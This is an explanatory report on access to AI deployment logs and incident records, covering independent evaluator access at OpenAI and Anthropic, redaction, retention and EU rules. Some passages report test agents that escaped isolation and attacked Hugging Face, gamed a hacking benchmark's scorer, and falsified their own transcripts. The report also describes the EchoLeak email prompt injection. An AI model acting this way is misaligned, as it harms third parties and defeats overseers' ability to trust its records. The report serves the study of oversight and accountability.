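# Who should control access to AI deployment logs and incident records

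## What records does a deployed AI system leave, and who holds them?

Companies that run advanced AI systems keep deployment logs, which record what a system received, what it produced and what actions it took. The part of a log that covers a single conversation, or a single run by an AI agent, is called a transcript. After an event that caused harm or nearly did, a company may also open an incident record, a file that gathers reports, evidence, analysis and remedies.

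Most of the people who want to see this material do not have it. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI (the developer of ChatGPT) was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. In August, OpenAI published a 37-page account of the incident, and two outside research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page account the same day, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). The outside organisations could write theirs because OpenAI gave them access. The central dispute is whether that decision should rest with the record holder, meaning the company or other organisation that physically controls the logs and files. The alternatives include regulators, courts and independent bodies.

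### One task, from request to result

An AI agent carries out a task by taking actions, such as editing files, browsing the web or making purchases. A program called the harness or scaffolding gives the AI model its instructions, runs the tools that the model's output calls for and feeds back the results.

Suppose a programmer at an online shop asks a coding agent to cap how many requests can reach the ordering system. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) lists the log entries for such a job in order. The first is the prompt, with the time it was entered. The second is the model's reasoning, which many current models write out before they act. Here, the model plans to check the company's guidelines and then add a standard traffic limiter. Next come a tool call, which is a request to write a particular file, and an entry for its result. The last entry is the agent's reply.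 The outcome, a saved change to the shop's code, is stored separately in the code repository. Kainan and Hershman call the transcript "only a pile of logs" unless someone links it to that change.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) argues that the log should cover the inputs and outputs of every component of the system, not only the model. An investigator would then also have the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), the text of any web page or email the agent read, and the results of any checks a second model ran on the first one's answers.

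Safety filters also leave records. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes fast classifiers that screen inputs and outputs, slower ones that re-examine whatever the fast ones flag, and offline monitors that search logs in bulk for failures the real-time filters may miss. OpenAI keeps classifier outputs with prompts and responses in what its developer guide calls abuse monitoring logs. Anthropic treats classifier scores from its consumer Claude plans as a separate record and keeps them longer than the flagged chats.

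Account data is another separate category, covering who the customer is, how much they used the system, what they paid, and what support they requested. This data usually identifies who was behind the activity.

The company's internal incident file is the last record created, and it exists only if someone notices the incident. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. The file also depends on what the company counts as an incident. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes near misses, but the definition from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, requires actual harm. A company using the OECD definition could therefore have a complete log of a near-disaster but no incident file on it. When a file does exist, it can be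 substantial. For example, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* is based on an internal reconstruction of the agents' activity, and outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, checked parts of that reconstruction.

### Who holds which part

When a business builds an agent on a developer's model, the usual division looks roughly like this.

| Record | Usual holder |
|---|---|
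| Prompts, outputs and model reasoning | The developer, or the cloud provider that serves the model |
| Tool calls and their results | The business customer that runs the harness; outside services keep their own side |
| Safety-filter flags | Whoever runs the filters, normally the developer or cloud provider |
| Account data | The company that sold the access |
| Permissions granted, browser settings, software on the machine | The user |
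| Incident file | Each organisation that investigated, separately |

This split makes events harder to reconstruct. Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Owns This Agent?* that when customers use a model over the internet, its developer sees only the calls that reach the model. The developer can't see the tools, the surrounding code or what the agent did to other people. The customer controls the tools and the code. The victim sees the harm and perhaps some network traffic, which identifies neither the developer nor the account.

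Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew whose agents had attacked it. OpenAI had separately noticed anomalies in its own evaluation, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. This was arguably an easy case, because OpenAI both developed the models and operated the agents. If a business customer had operated the agents, a third organisation would have held much of the evidence.

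Cloud providers may also hold logs, because many businesses rent models through Amazon Web Services (AWS), Google or Microsoft instead of buying from the developer. For Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2, among Anthropic's most capable models, AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS keeps prompts and outputs and may review them, and that Anthropic does not receive them. Anthropic nonetheless requires human review as a condition of access. When a customer buys the same models directly, Anthropic holds the logs.

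In 2026 both developers also began to give business customers more control over logs. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that keeps content on infrastructure the customer controls, or in storage that only the customer's keys can unlock. Automated systems scan the content, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert unless the customer shares more. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar arrangement, in which monitoring data can be stored in the customer's own cloud account and flags go to the customer's staff.

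These schemes address a real concern about confidentiality, and banks in particular pressed for them. But if the customer is a bank using such a scheme, a regulator with a valid legal demand against OpenAI might get only an alert category and a severity level, because the bank would hold the conversations.

Even the records that one party holds may be scattered. When several agents work on a job together, the evidence for a single decision is spread across each agent's local context, the tool logs and the messages between agents, according to *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (2026). Those logs show what happened, but the reason an action was authorised was often in a prompt or a chain of reasoning that the system discarded when the task ended. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) raises the same problem for attacks, because the text an attacker slipped into an agent's context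 may be gone by the time anyone investigates.

### What an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues borrow their method from fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident back through a chain of causes and do not stop at the last mistake. For an agent they look in three places. System factors are choices the developer made in advance, such as the training data, the system prompt and the scaffolding. Contextual factors belong to the particular run: a malicious web page, say, or a tool with more permissions than the task required. Cognitive errors are the visible failures within the run, where the agent overlooked an input, misread it, chose badly or botched the action. (The term is a label for analysis and assumes nothing about a human-like mind.)

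To tell these apart, investigators need the activity logs, documentation of the system and of recent changes to it, and details of the tools, including what state a tool was in before and after the agent used it. Sometimes they also need access to the model itself so that they can re-run the incident.

Without deployment logs, Ezell and colleagues could only partly explain EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. Researchers reported the flaw and Microsoft fixed it. From the public advisories, Ezell and colleagues could establish that Copilot's defences had failed to filter the malicious input or catch the harmful output, but not why the model followed the hidden instructions. It may have failed to distinguish them from the user's own requests, or it may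 have recognised the difference and followed them anyway. These two faults probably need different fixes. To tell which one occurred, they would need logs of the email and the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning (which, they concede, does not always reflect how a model reached its output), and records of Copilot's defences before and after the patch.

An incident report would not have settled this and is not really meant to. Full logs contain personal and confidential material, so Ezell and colleagues propose that the report include redacted extracts, the exact model and system version, and some basic facts about the tools. The developer would keep the complete logs for investigators who ask. Even the model's name might not be recorded, since that field is optional in Kainan and Hershman's proposed session log.

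There is also no agreement on what an incident report is for. Sidhu and colleagues find that some report designs are meant to support causal analysis, while others are meant only to identify incidents that deserve a closer look. A report of the second kind is nearly useless to anyone who can't access the underlying records. Public databases contain even less, since the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw on news articles and have no activity logs.

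The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR thinks independent investigators should be able to run the models involved in the attack, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar episodes. A right to read transcripts would meet only one of these four requests.

### Four powers over a record

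People who argue about "control" of these records may mean the power to keep a record, read it, let somebody else read it, or publish from it. Keeping a record includes deciding whether it exists, where it is stored and for how long.

One party often keeps the logs while another reads them or sets the terms. On Amazon's cloud, AWS keeps the logs and reads some of them, on terms that Anthropic set. Under Anthropic's new scheme, the customer keeps the logs and Anthropic's software reads them. One bank described this as "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." Access can also be restricted within the company that keeps the records. For business customers whose data was previously not retained, Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that by default no employee can read what the company now retains. A small group of approved reviewers can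 open conversations through a controlled route, for instance after an automated flag, and each time they do, an entry is added to a log that they cannot alter. Such a log is an audit trail, a time-ordered record of who did what to a system or its data, kept so that others can check it.

The Hugging Face investigation divided these powers differently. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI kept the records and chose to let the three investigators read them. The investigators published their findings, but OpenAI could redact passages before publication. They state that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions. The public cannot check this. Hugging Face, by contrast,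 wrote its disclosure from its own logs and needed nobody's permission.

### Who wants access, and for what

- Regulators want to check whether companies met their legal duties, and to compare cases across companies, which no single company can do from its own files.
- Incident investigators want the cause of one event, and for that they need nearly everything about it.
- Researchers mostly want many records instead of one, to find recurring failures. Names seldom matter to them.
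- Litigants want proof of what a company knew and when, so the internal incident file may be worth more to them than the transcript.
- Police want the person or account behind an agent, and evidence that will stand up in court.
- Injured users, and victims who never used the system at all, want to know whose agent it was, to have someone stop it, and to have grounds for a remedy.
- Journalists want material they can print. Since the public databases depend on news reports, whatever reporters cannot see tends to be missing there too.

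Some of these needs require much less access than others. To find the account behind a harmful agent, Chocron and colleagues propose that an authorised body plant a distinctive string, such as an invented returns code, where the agent will read it. The developer then searches its logs from a narrow window of time for that string and identifies the matching account, so no outsider reads the logs. A root-cause investigation cannot work that way, and a journalist gains little from a right to read logs without a right to publish what they contain.

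Several of these groups could act through an oversight body, an organisation outside the record holder whose job is to examine its conduct. Such a body may depend on cooperation, or it may have the power to issue a subpoena, a legal demand for documents or testimony. An administrative subpoena is one that a public body issues without first going to court, though a court can enforce it. An oversight body also risks capture, which means coming to serve the interests of those it oversees.

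Civilian bodies that oversee the police have faced these problems for decades, and they too started with the evidence held by the organisation under scrutiny. Someone who complains about an officer has their memory and perhaps a phone video, while the force has the body-camera footage, dispatch records, the officer's disciplinary history and its internal inquiry file. Cities have fought over whether civilian overseers may obtain that material, who should serve as overseers and what they may publish, so there is a long record of what has been tried and what resulted. The comparison is imperfect because a police force is a public body that keeps most of its own files, whereas AI logs mostly record customers' private business and may be spread over four organisations.

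## What happens when the company decides what outsiders may see?

So far, outsiders have mostly read frontier companies' internal transcripts by invitation. In February and March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, but METR needed their approval to disclose non-public facts. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted.

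The pilot was a general survey, so no company had a particular failure to explain. Voluntary access was tested harder that summer, when METR and Redwood Research investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and again in the autumn, when METR assessed how much faster Anthropic was improving its models.

### Six days at OpenAI

The attack grew out of a hacking test. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into a piece of software and bring back a hidden string as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work in isolation. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents given those tasks started looking for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 agents shared an improvised message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying to learn how the automated scorer worked more than to steal the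 answers.

Nobody outside OpenAI could have identified that aim without the company's cooperation. Hugging Face had logs of what the agents did on its servers, but the agents' written reasoning was in OpenAI's transcripts.

The original plan was a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. In their first report, the three investigators raised questions about how OpenAI had put the datasets together. OpenAI invited them back on 5 and 6 August to clear up those questions and run more experiments. In their second report, they noted that the data was still incomplete, so OpenAI invited them a third time, on 15 and 16 August, and gave them a more comprehensive set of transcripts. They eventually had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board.

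METR credits OpenAI for sharing the broader data and thinks the data made the report much stronger. But the investigators could return, both times, only because OpenAI invited them. Their only leverage was a draft that pointed out the gaps. A less willing company could have stopped after two days, and the public would have received a report based on the first, narrower batch of data.

OpenAI also decided which dates the investigation would cover, 26 June to 13 July. Almost all the transcripts that the team reviewed came from 7 July or later. The investigation addressed seven questions, including the sequence of the agents' main actions, how the agents collaborated, why they joined an attack that they recognised in their own reasoning as outside their assigned tasks, and how they tried to tamper with their transcripts. It did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later compromise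 of OpenAI's own infrastructure, how OpenAI ran its internal investigation, or the fixes OpenAI planned.

METR's investigators could explain what the agents did, but they had no mandate to assess whether OpenAI had responded well. This is like letting a civilian reviewer watch police body-camera footage on condition that they leave the internal inquiry alone. The investigators also didn't see OpenAI's own report before it was published, or check its claims. Because the two accounts appeared on the same day, readers might wrongly assume that METR had confirmed OpenAI's version.

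Even within these limits, the evidence was incomplete. METR estimates that its datasets lacked a small fraction of the communication and activity related to the attack, such as agents' use of smaller message boards. Agents had also falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts that the team evaluated. All the falsification that the team saw was small in scale, but the 7% figure includes only what was detected. The agents' reasoning indicates that they expected the scorer to check their transcripts, though as METR understands it, OpenAI never built such a check.

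The transcripts were extremely long, and the team delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free credits for running AI models, and OpenAI gave it unusually high usage limits. OpenAI thus supplied much of the computing for the analysis, as well as the records and the premises. To avoid this dependence, an oversight body would need a large computing budget of its own.

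OpenAI had agreed from the start that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version of the report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty for intellectual property reasons and removed some figures about the scale of the data. The investigators paraphrased other passages and marked the paraphrases. A paraphrase keeps most of the sense, but it gives readers the investigators' interpretation instead of the evidence, and METR concedes that it was sometimes unsure what part of a passage meant.

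A company can also influence a report in ways that don't show up as redactions. After OpenAI commented on the draft, the investigators made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. They also knew that their report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. METR acknowledges that this affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its substantive conclusions. It is hard to see how METR could remove this pressure as long as its next investigation depends on some company's goodwill.

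### Evidence outside the chosen dates

On 9 September the US senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about the limits on the investigation (Office of Senator Blumenthal, 2026). He cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week of the agents' activity. He also cited researchers who had since found nearly 20,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's on an abandoned German website. The agents had apparently been using the site for weeks to communicate with one another.

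The complaint about a single week is roughly fair, since nearly all the transcripts came from the last seven days of the official eighteen-day period. According to Blumenthal, the researchers who studied the German site suggest that OpenAI knew about it by June. If so, at least some of the posts were made before the week METR concentrated on.

Blumenthal is an advocate with his own bill to make independent audits mandatory, and his letter consists of allegations and questions. It does not establish that OpenAI kept the posts from the investigators. Still, the researchers could find the posts because they were on a public website. If agents had done the same thing inside OpenAI's systems before 26 June, the investigators' remit would not have covered it, and no other outsider could have looked.

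Blumenthal also asked whether OpenAI had refused any requests from METR or Redwood, and whether the two groups had unrestricted access to the prompt logs for the whole operation. These are good questions to ask about any voluntary arrangement, because a report can be accurate about everything its authors read and still mislead readers who do not know which requests the company refused.

### The argument over who may publish what

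In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control". A few days later, OpenAI said that they should have "editorial independence". However, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cites two people familiar with the companies' private negotiations, who said that both had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

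The companies worried that embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company with some of the access its staff have, could take secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having company employees watch the evaluators as they worked, and preventing evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

Each measure would weaken oversight in some way. An employee who watches an evaluator learns which leads the evaluator is following. If a ban on simultaneous work applied to whole organisations, METR could not repeat its spring pilot, which covered four companies in one month. Regulators would then lose the cross-company comparisons they need.

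*AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over publication until at least 5 October, according to the two sources. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before decide their own methods, findings and what to publish. A firm that is new to Anthropic's models, however, needs the company's approval for its reports until it knows those models better. OpenAI denied seeking a veto over entire reports. By its account, it normally cuts only confidential details, and evaluators are free to tell readers if it has cut a lot.

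Anthropic treats new evaluators differently by reserving the right to approve their reports, and these are the evaluators whose conclusions it can least predict. Its reason is understandable, since an evaluator who misunderstands a model may publish something wrong, but a right to correct errors would be enough to address that.

Stan also mentions a contract that Reuters saw. According to its text, the laboratories already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Stan does not name the laboratories, but if the description is right, at least some AI companies have accepted terms far looser than a company veto.

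### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

On 15 October, two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced that it had started to give a METR team "employee-like access". Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to be publicly accountable, but that some of the relevant information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. So evaluators would get deep access to the information and then share evidence and conclusions about risk with the public.

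Anthropic gave six METR staff company equipment and workspace but kept the power to require certain redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

The first large product of this access appeared on 5 November. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR staff did the work of about two and a half full-time people at Anthropic, according to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the results on the news blog Bot Mutiny. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power for training, headcount and the use of AI. METR again took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

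METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times. Bot Mutiny reports that one benchmark index gave 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from all developers. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but called that judgement substantially uncertain.

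METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for METR's main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential material that might help other developers move faster. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing the information Anthropic wanted to protect.

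According to METR, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers on both sides were unsure what to make of it. This seems more concerning than reassuring, even if publication would not have settled the question. When evidence is ambiguous, readers need to see how someone reached a conclusion from it, and other specialists might well have interpreted it differently.

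Anthropic did not prevent METR from disagreeing with it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared on the same day, METR agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an Anthropic risk report for not adequately supporting its conclusion. METR published that review together with an updated one, which anticipated changes to Anthropic's text.

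These published criticisms count against the idea that an evaluator can only flatter the company that invited it. The public knows that METR and Anthropic disagree about the warning threshold, but it still has little basis for deciding who is right.

Anthropic told Reuters in October that established evaluators decide what to publish. That is accurate if it refers to METR's conclusions, but hard to reconcile with the redactions in the November assessment if it refers to evidence. Amodei's September promise had the same limit, since it covered only "key findings".

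Anthropic cut more than OpenAI did, probably more because of the subject of each investigation than because Anthropic is more secretive. At OpenAI the investigators were studying how some test agents had misbehaved, and most of that evidence would be of limited use to a competitor. At Anthropic they were studying how productive the company's research was, and the best evidence on that would be very useful to a competitor. A source with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk, which leads to arguments and redactions. If so, a general right to redact trade secrets would remove little from some investigations and most of the evidence from others.

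### Comparing the terms

In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors: METR, Apollo Research (which tests models for deception), Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies the inner workings of models). According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026), each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the terms of its six-week pilot in more detail, which allows a comparison with the two METR exercises.

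| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, August–November | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the scope | OpenAI chose the dates; seven questions were in scope | METR chooses its own methods, by Anthropic's account | Both agreed the subject; OpenAI decides on any further access |
| What evaluators can read | About 1,300 test transcripts with raw reasoning, and the agents' messages | Internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use; a private version of the risk report | Selected evaluations, transcripts of past training and test runs, safety documents |
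| Who redacts | OpenAI, for any non-public information | Anthropic, for any non-public information | OpenAI, for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| Who can delay publication | OpenAI saw the text first | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto | OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for a delay |
| How disputes end | With agreed wording, or a public statement that something important is missing | METR can disclose that redactions occurred and whether its findings depended on them | Appeal to OpenAI's executives and a board committee; Transluce can disclose restrictions that affected its conclusions |
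| Who can terminate | Each return visit needed OpenAI's invitation | Anthropic gives the access voluntarily | The announced terms name nobody; the pilot lasts six weeks |

In every case the company makes the final decision about what counts as non-public, and the evaluator's main remedy is to tell readers that something is missing. This remedy is useful because METR's earlier statements that nothing important was missing are more believable now that METR has also reported that something important was. But readers still cannot learn from such a statement what they would have concluded from the missing evidence.

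The Transluce pilot improves on the earlier arrangements in one respect. Transluce will report publicly what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. That would answer, for this pilot at least, the question Blumenthal had to ask OpenAI in a letter. Transluce will also document its working conditions according to AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, so readers should be able to compare them with conditions elsewhere.

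The terms are otherwise strict. OpenAI must approve each Transluce staff member who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. (Whether companies should choose and fund their own evaluators is a separate problem.) Transluce has wider access than outside evaluators have generally had, but says it is not comparable to an employee's.

The most serious restriction concerns models that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce can examine at least one of them but cannot publish any results about it. One of the models whose agents took part in the July incident was also internal, and METR was able to write about its agents' conduct. If the Transluce rule had applied to METR and the model had stayed internal, much of the Hugging Face report might have been unpublishable. The rule also keeps the public from learning about the newest systems while only the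 company is using them.

The appeal route is unusual and could be useful. If Transluce and its contact at OpenAI disagree about access or redactions, either the executives or the Safety and Security Committee can take up the matter. The committee belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, and Transluce can approach it directly. The committee will also receive the findings without redactions, so at least one group besides the company's management will have both the full and redacted versions. How much this protects the public depends on how independent the committee is in practice. Blumenthal asked in his letter when the committee had learned about the agents' breaches, and whether OpenAI had rejected any of its recommendations.

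Transluce's announced terms give nobody an explicit right to end the pilot early, but OpenAI supplies the workspace, devices and computing, and could presumably stop the work by withdrawing them. A company can also decline a review before it starts. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute for testing. A month later, Anthropic announced METR's new access. It may have had good reasons for declining the test, but a company that can choose which reviewers to admit has a large say in which questions anyone asks.

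### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators learn much from employees, who know which records exist and can explain them. A dispute at OpenAI raised the question of how freely employees can talk. On 9 October, the company confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI accused them of a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". OpenAI denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* reports the same grounds.

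The researchers give a different account. Korbak wrote that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI told him it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. Balesni had been working across companies on commitments to keep advanced AI systems open to monitoring. In a joint letter, the three wrote that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. He believes that OpenAI dismissed them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. ABC News reports no specific allegation about Wang, and only Korbak is on record as linking his dismissal to METR, so these accounts do not establish that OpenAI dismissed all three for sharing information with evaluators.

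Both accounts of Korbak's case could be partly right. An employee whose job is to talk to an evaluator can still break a confidentiality rule while doing it. OpenAI has not said publicly what he shared or which rule he broke, so outsiders cannot judge whether the dismissal was fair.

The effect on other employees does not depend on who was right. The three researchers fear that the dismissals, and the way OpenAI communicated about them, have discouraged staff from speaking openly about safety. METR had thanked OpenAI's staff in August for answering questions and collecting data. An employee who is unsure which answer might get them fired will probably give shorter answers, and METR would have no way of knowing what it missed. A written rule about what employees may tell an evaluator would help. Transluce's announced terms include neither such a rule nor protection for employees who cooperate.

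### Do the companies' reasons hold up?

Companies have reason to worry about trade secrets, since embedded evaluators see information that rivals would like to have, and Reuters notes that AI companies are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major share offerings. Trade secrecy is a reason to keep material from the public and competitors, but not from everyone outside the company, and it doesn't justify letting the company alone decide what counts as a secret. A regulator or a second evaluator could read the full version under a duty of confidentiality and judge whether each redaction was necessary. OpenAI has accepted part of this idea by agreeing that its board committee should receive Transluce's unredacted findings.

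Security is a stronger reason in principle, because some details of an attack or a weakness could help someone repeat the attack or exploit the weakness. But the companies gave other reasons for the redactions described above. OpenAI's limit on reasoning quotations was about intellectual property, and Anthropic's explanation was about other AI developers. A company could argue that helping other developers go faster is itself dangerous, especially if they are less careful. But that company also benefits commercially from the redaction, which is a good reason for somebody else to check the argument.

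The best argument for voluntary access may be speed. The investigators arrived at OpenAI sixteen days after the period they were studying ended, while the company's own inquiry was still going on, and they published four weeks later. At Anthropic, METR published one week after its staff finished work. Legislation tends to take much longer, and Blumenthal's bill for mandatory audits had not become law when he wrote his letter. Speed is a good reason for companies to keep inviting evaluators, but it is a weak argument against also giving someone a legal right of access for cases where a company doesn't invite them or the invitation doesn't cover the right dates.

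METR called the Hugging Face investigation an "excellent precedent" for independent investigation of such incidents. METR hopes for further invitations and has admitted that this affected its drafting, so the claim needs checking against what happened next. It has held up fairly well on access. Within three months, OpenAI had signed agreements with four outside organisations, and Anthropic had given METR access for much longer than OpenAI did in the summer. The claim has held up less well on publication, since the longer stay at Anthropic ended in much heavier redaction and the Transluce pilot rules out results about internal models.

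The precedent also doesn't cover logs from customers' deployments. The transcripts that METR read at OpenAI came from an internal test, and the ones that Transluce will read come from training and evaluation runs, so OpenAI could share them without exposing a customer's conversations. If an agent harmed someone while working for a bank or a hospital, the deployment logs would contain confidential information about the customer and perhaps its patients or clients, and OpenAI might not hold all of the logs.

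## Will the records still exist, and can they be trusted?

A right to read deployment logs is of little use if the record holder has already deleted them, and AI companies delete most customer logs on a schedule. The usual limit is 30 days for businesses that connect their own software to a model. OpenAI keeps its abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, and according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, the company deletes prompts and outputs within the same period. Anthropic's *API and data retention* and *How long do you store my data?* describe other records that last much longer.

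| Record | How long the company keeps it | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse monitoring logs | Up to 30 days | Approved customers can keep their content out; legal duties or a risk of harm can extend the period |
| OpenAI: stored conversations and agent data | Until the customer deletes them | Some items remain for 30 days after deletion |
| Anthropic: business prompts and outputs | Up to 30 days | Zero retention for approved customers |
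| Anthropic: the same, for its most capable models | At least 30 days | Temporary zero retention for eligible customers; storage that the customer controls |
| Anthropic: content that safety systems flag | Up to two years | Applies even to customers with zero retention |
| Anthropic: transcripts of agents it hosts | Until the customer deletes them | None by default |
| Anthropic: consumer chats | Up to 30 days after the user deletes them | Up to five years if the user allows training |

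Records of the same kind of work can be kept for different lengths of time, depending on the product. For example, if a company's staff run Claude Code on their own machines, Anthropic's compliance system stores the session transcripts for six years by default.

Approved customers can negotiate the retention period down to zero. Anthropic then normally stores no prompts or responses after returning an answer, though it still keeps its safety classifiers' results and may keep the conversations they flag. An investigator might therefore be able to read a flagged conversation, but if the classifiers did not flag the incident, Anthropic would probably have no record of what the agent wrote. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may be impossible in such cases and suggest that strict rules on who qualifies for zero retention could at least reduce misuse.

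Anthropic withdrew the zero-retention option for its most capable models in June 2026. It explained that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as when someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the safeguards. By September, the company had partly reversed this decision. According to *Covered Models*, Anthropic offers eligible customers zero retention for internal business use until its customer-controlled storage system is ready.

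Anthropic chose its 30-day retention period to catch misuse, and that is a short time for an accident investigation. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine the period from 26 June to 13 July, and their investigators arrived on 29 July. The agents had misbehaved in an internal test, not in a customer's deployment. If a 30-day rule had applied to the transcripts, the first three days would already have been missing when the investigators arrived, and nothing would have been left by their third visit on 15 August.

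### The European minimum

The EU's AI Act sets a longer minimum for "high-risk" systems, which include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires the provider (the company that develops the system or puts its name on it) to keep the logs under its control for at least six months. Article 26(6) requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to do the same for the logs under its own control.

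None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU passed an amendment postponing them. That amendment is now in force, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Leaseurope, a trade body for the leasing industry, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products.

Six months would have been long enough for the Hugging Face investigation, but the Act would probably not have covered those test agents, and it doesn't cover an ordinary coding agent either. The Act also gives the provider considerable discretion over what to log. Article 12 lists minimum contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, and otherwise describes the purposes the logs must serve.

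Responsibility is also uneven when one company builds on another's model. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) examines a hiring tool built on a third party's model. The company that builds the tool must comply with the high-risk rules but may not be able to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer. The developer holds part of the log, but Article 19 does not appear to require the developer to keep that part, because it isn't the provider of the hiring tool.

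### Stopping the deletion after an incident

A preservation hold suspends scheduled deletion, and the company usually decides when to impose one. Anthropic may keep content that its automated systems flag. If the customer controls the encryption keys, Anthropic re-encrypts the preserved content so that it no longer depends on those keys, and the customer can't end an investigation by withdrawing one. According to Anthropic's *Access Transparency*, customers enrolled in that scheme receive notice of the hold within two business days.

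OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer when it needs to investigate or prevent severe risks. It notifies the customer in writing first, and from then on it may keep whatever its classifiers flag. The conversations that first raised suspicion are still lost, and the notice gives a dishonest customer time to stop before OpenAI starts keeping flagged content.

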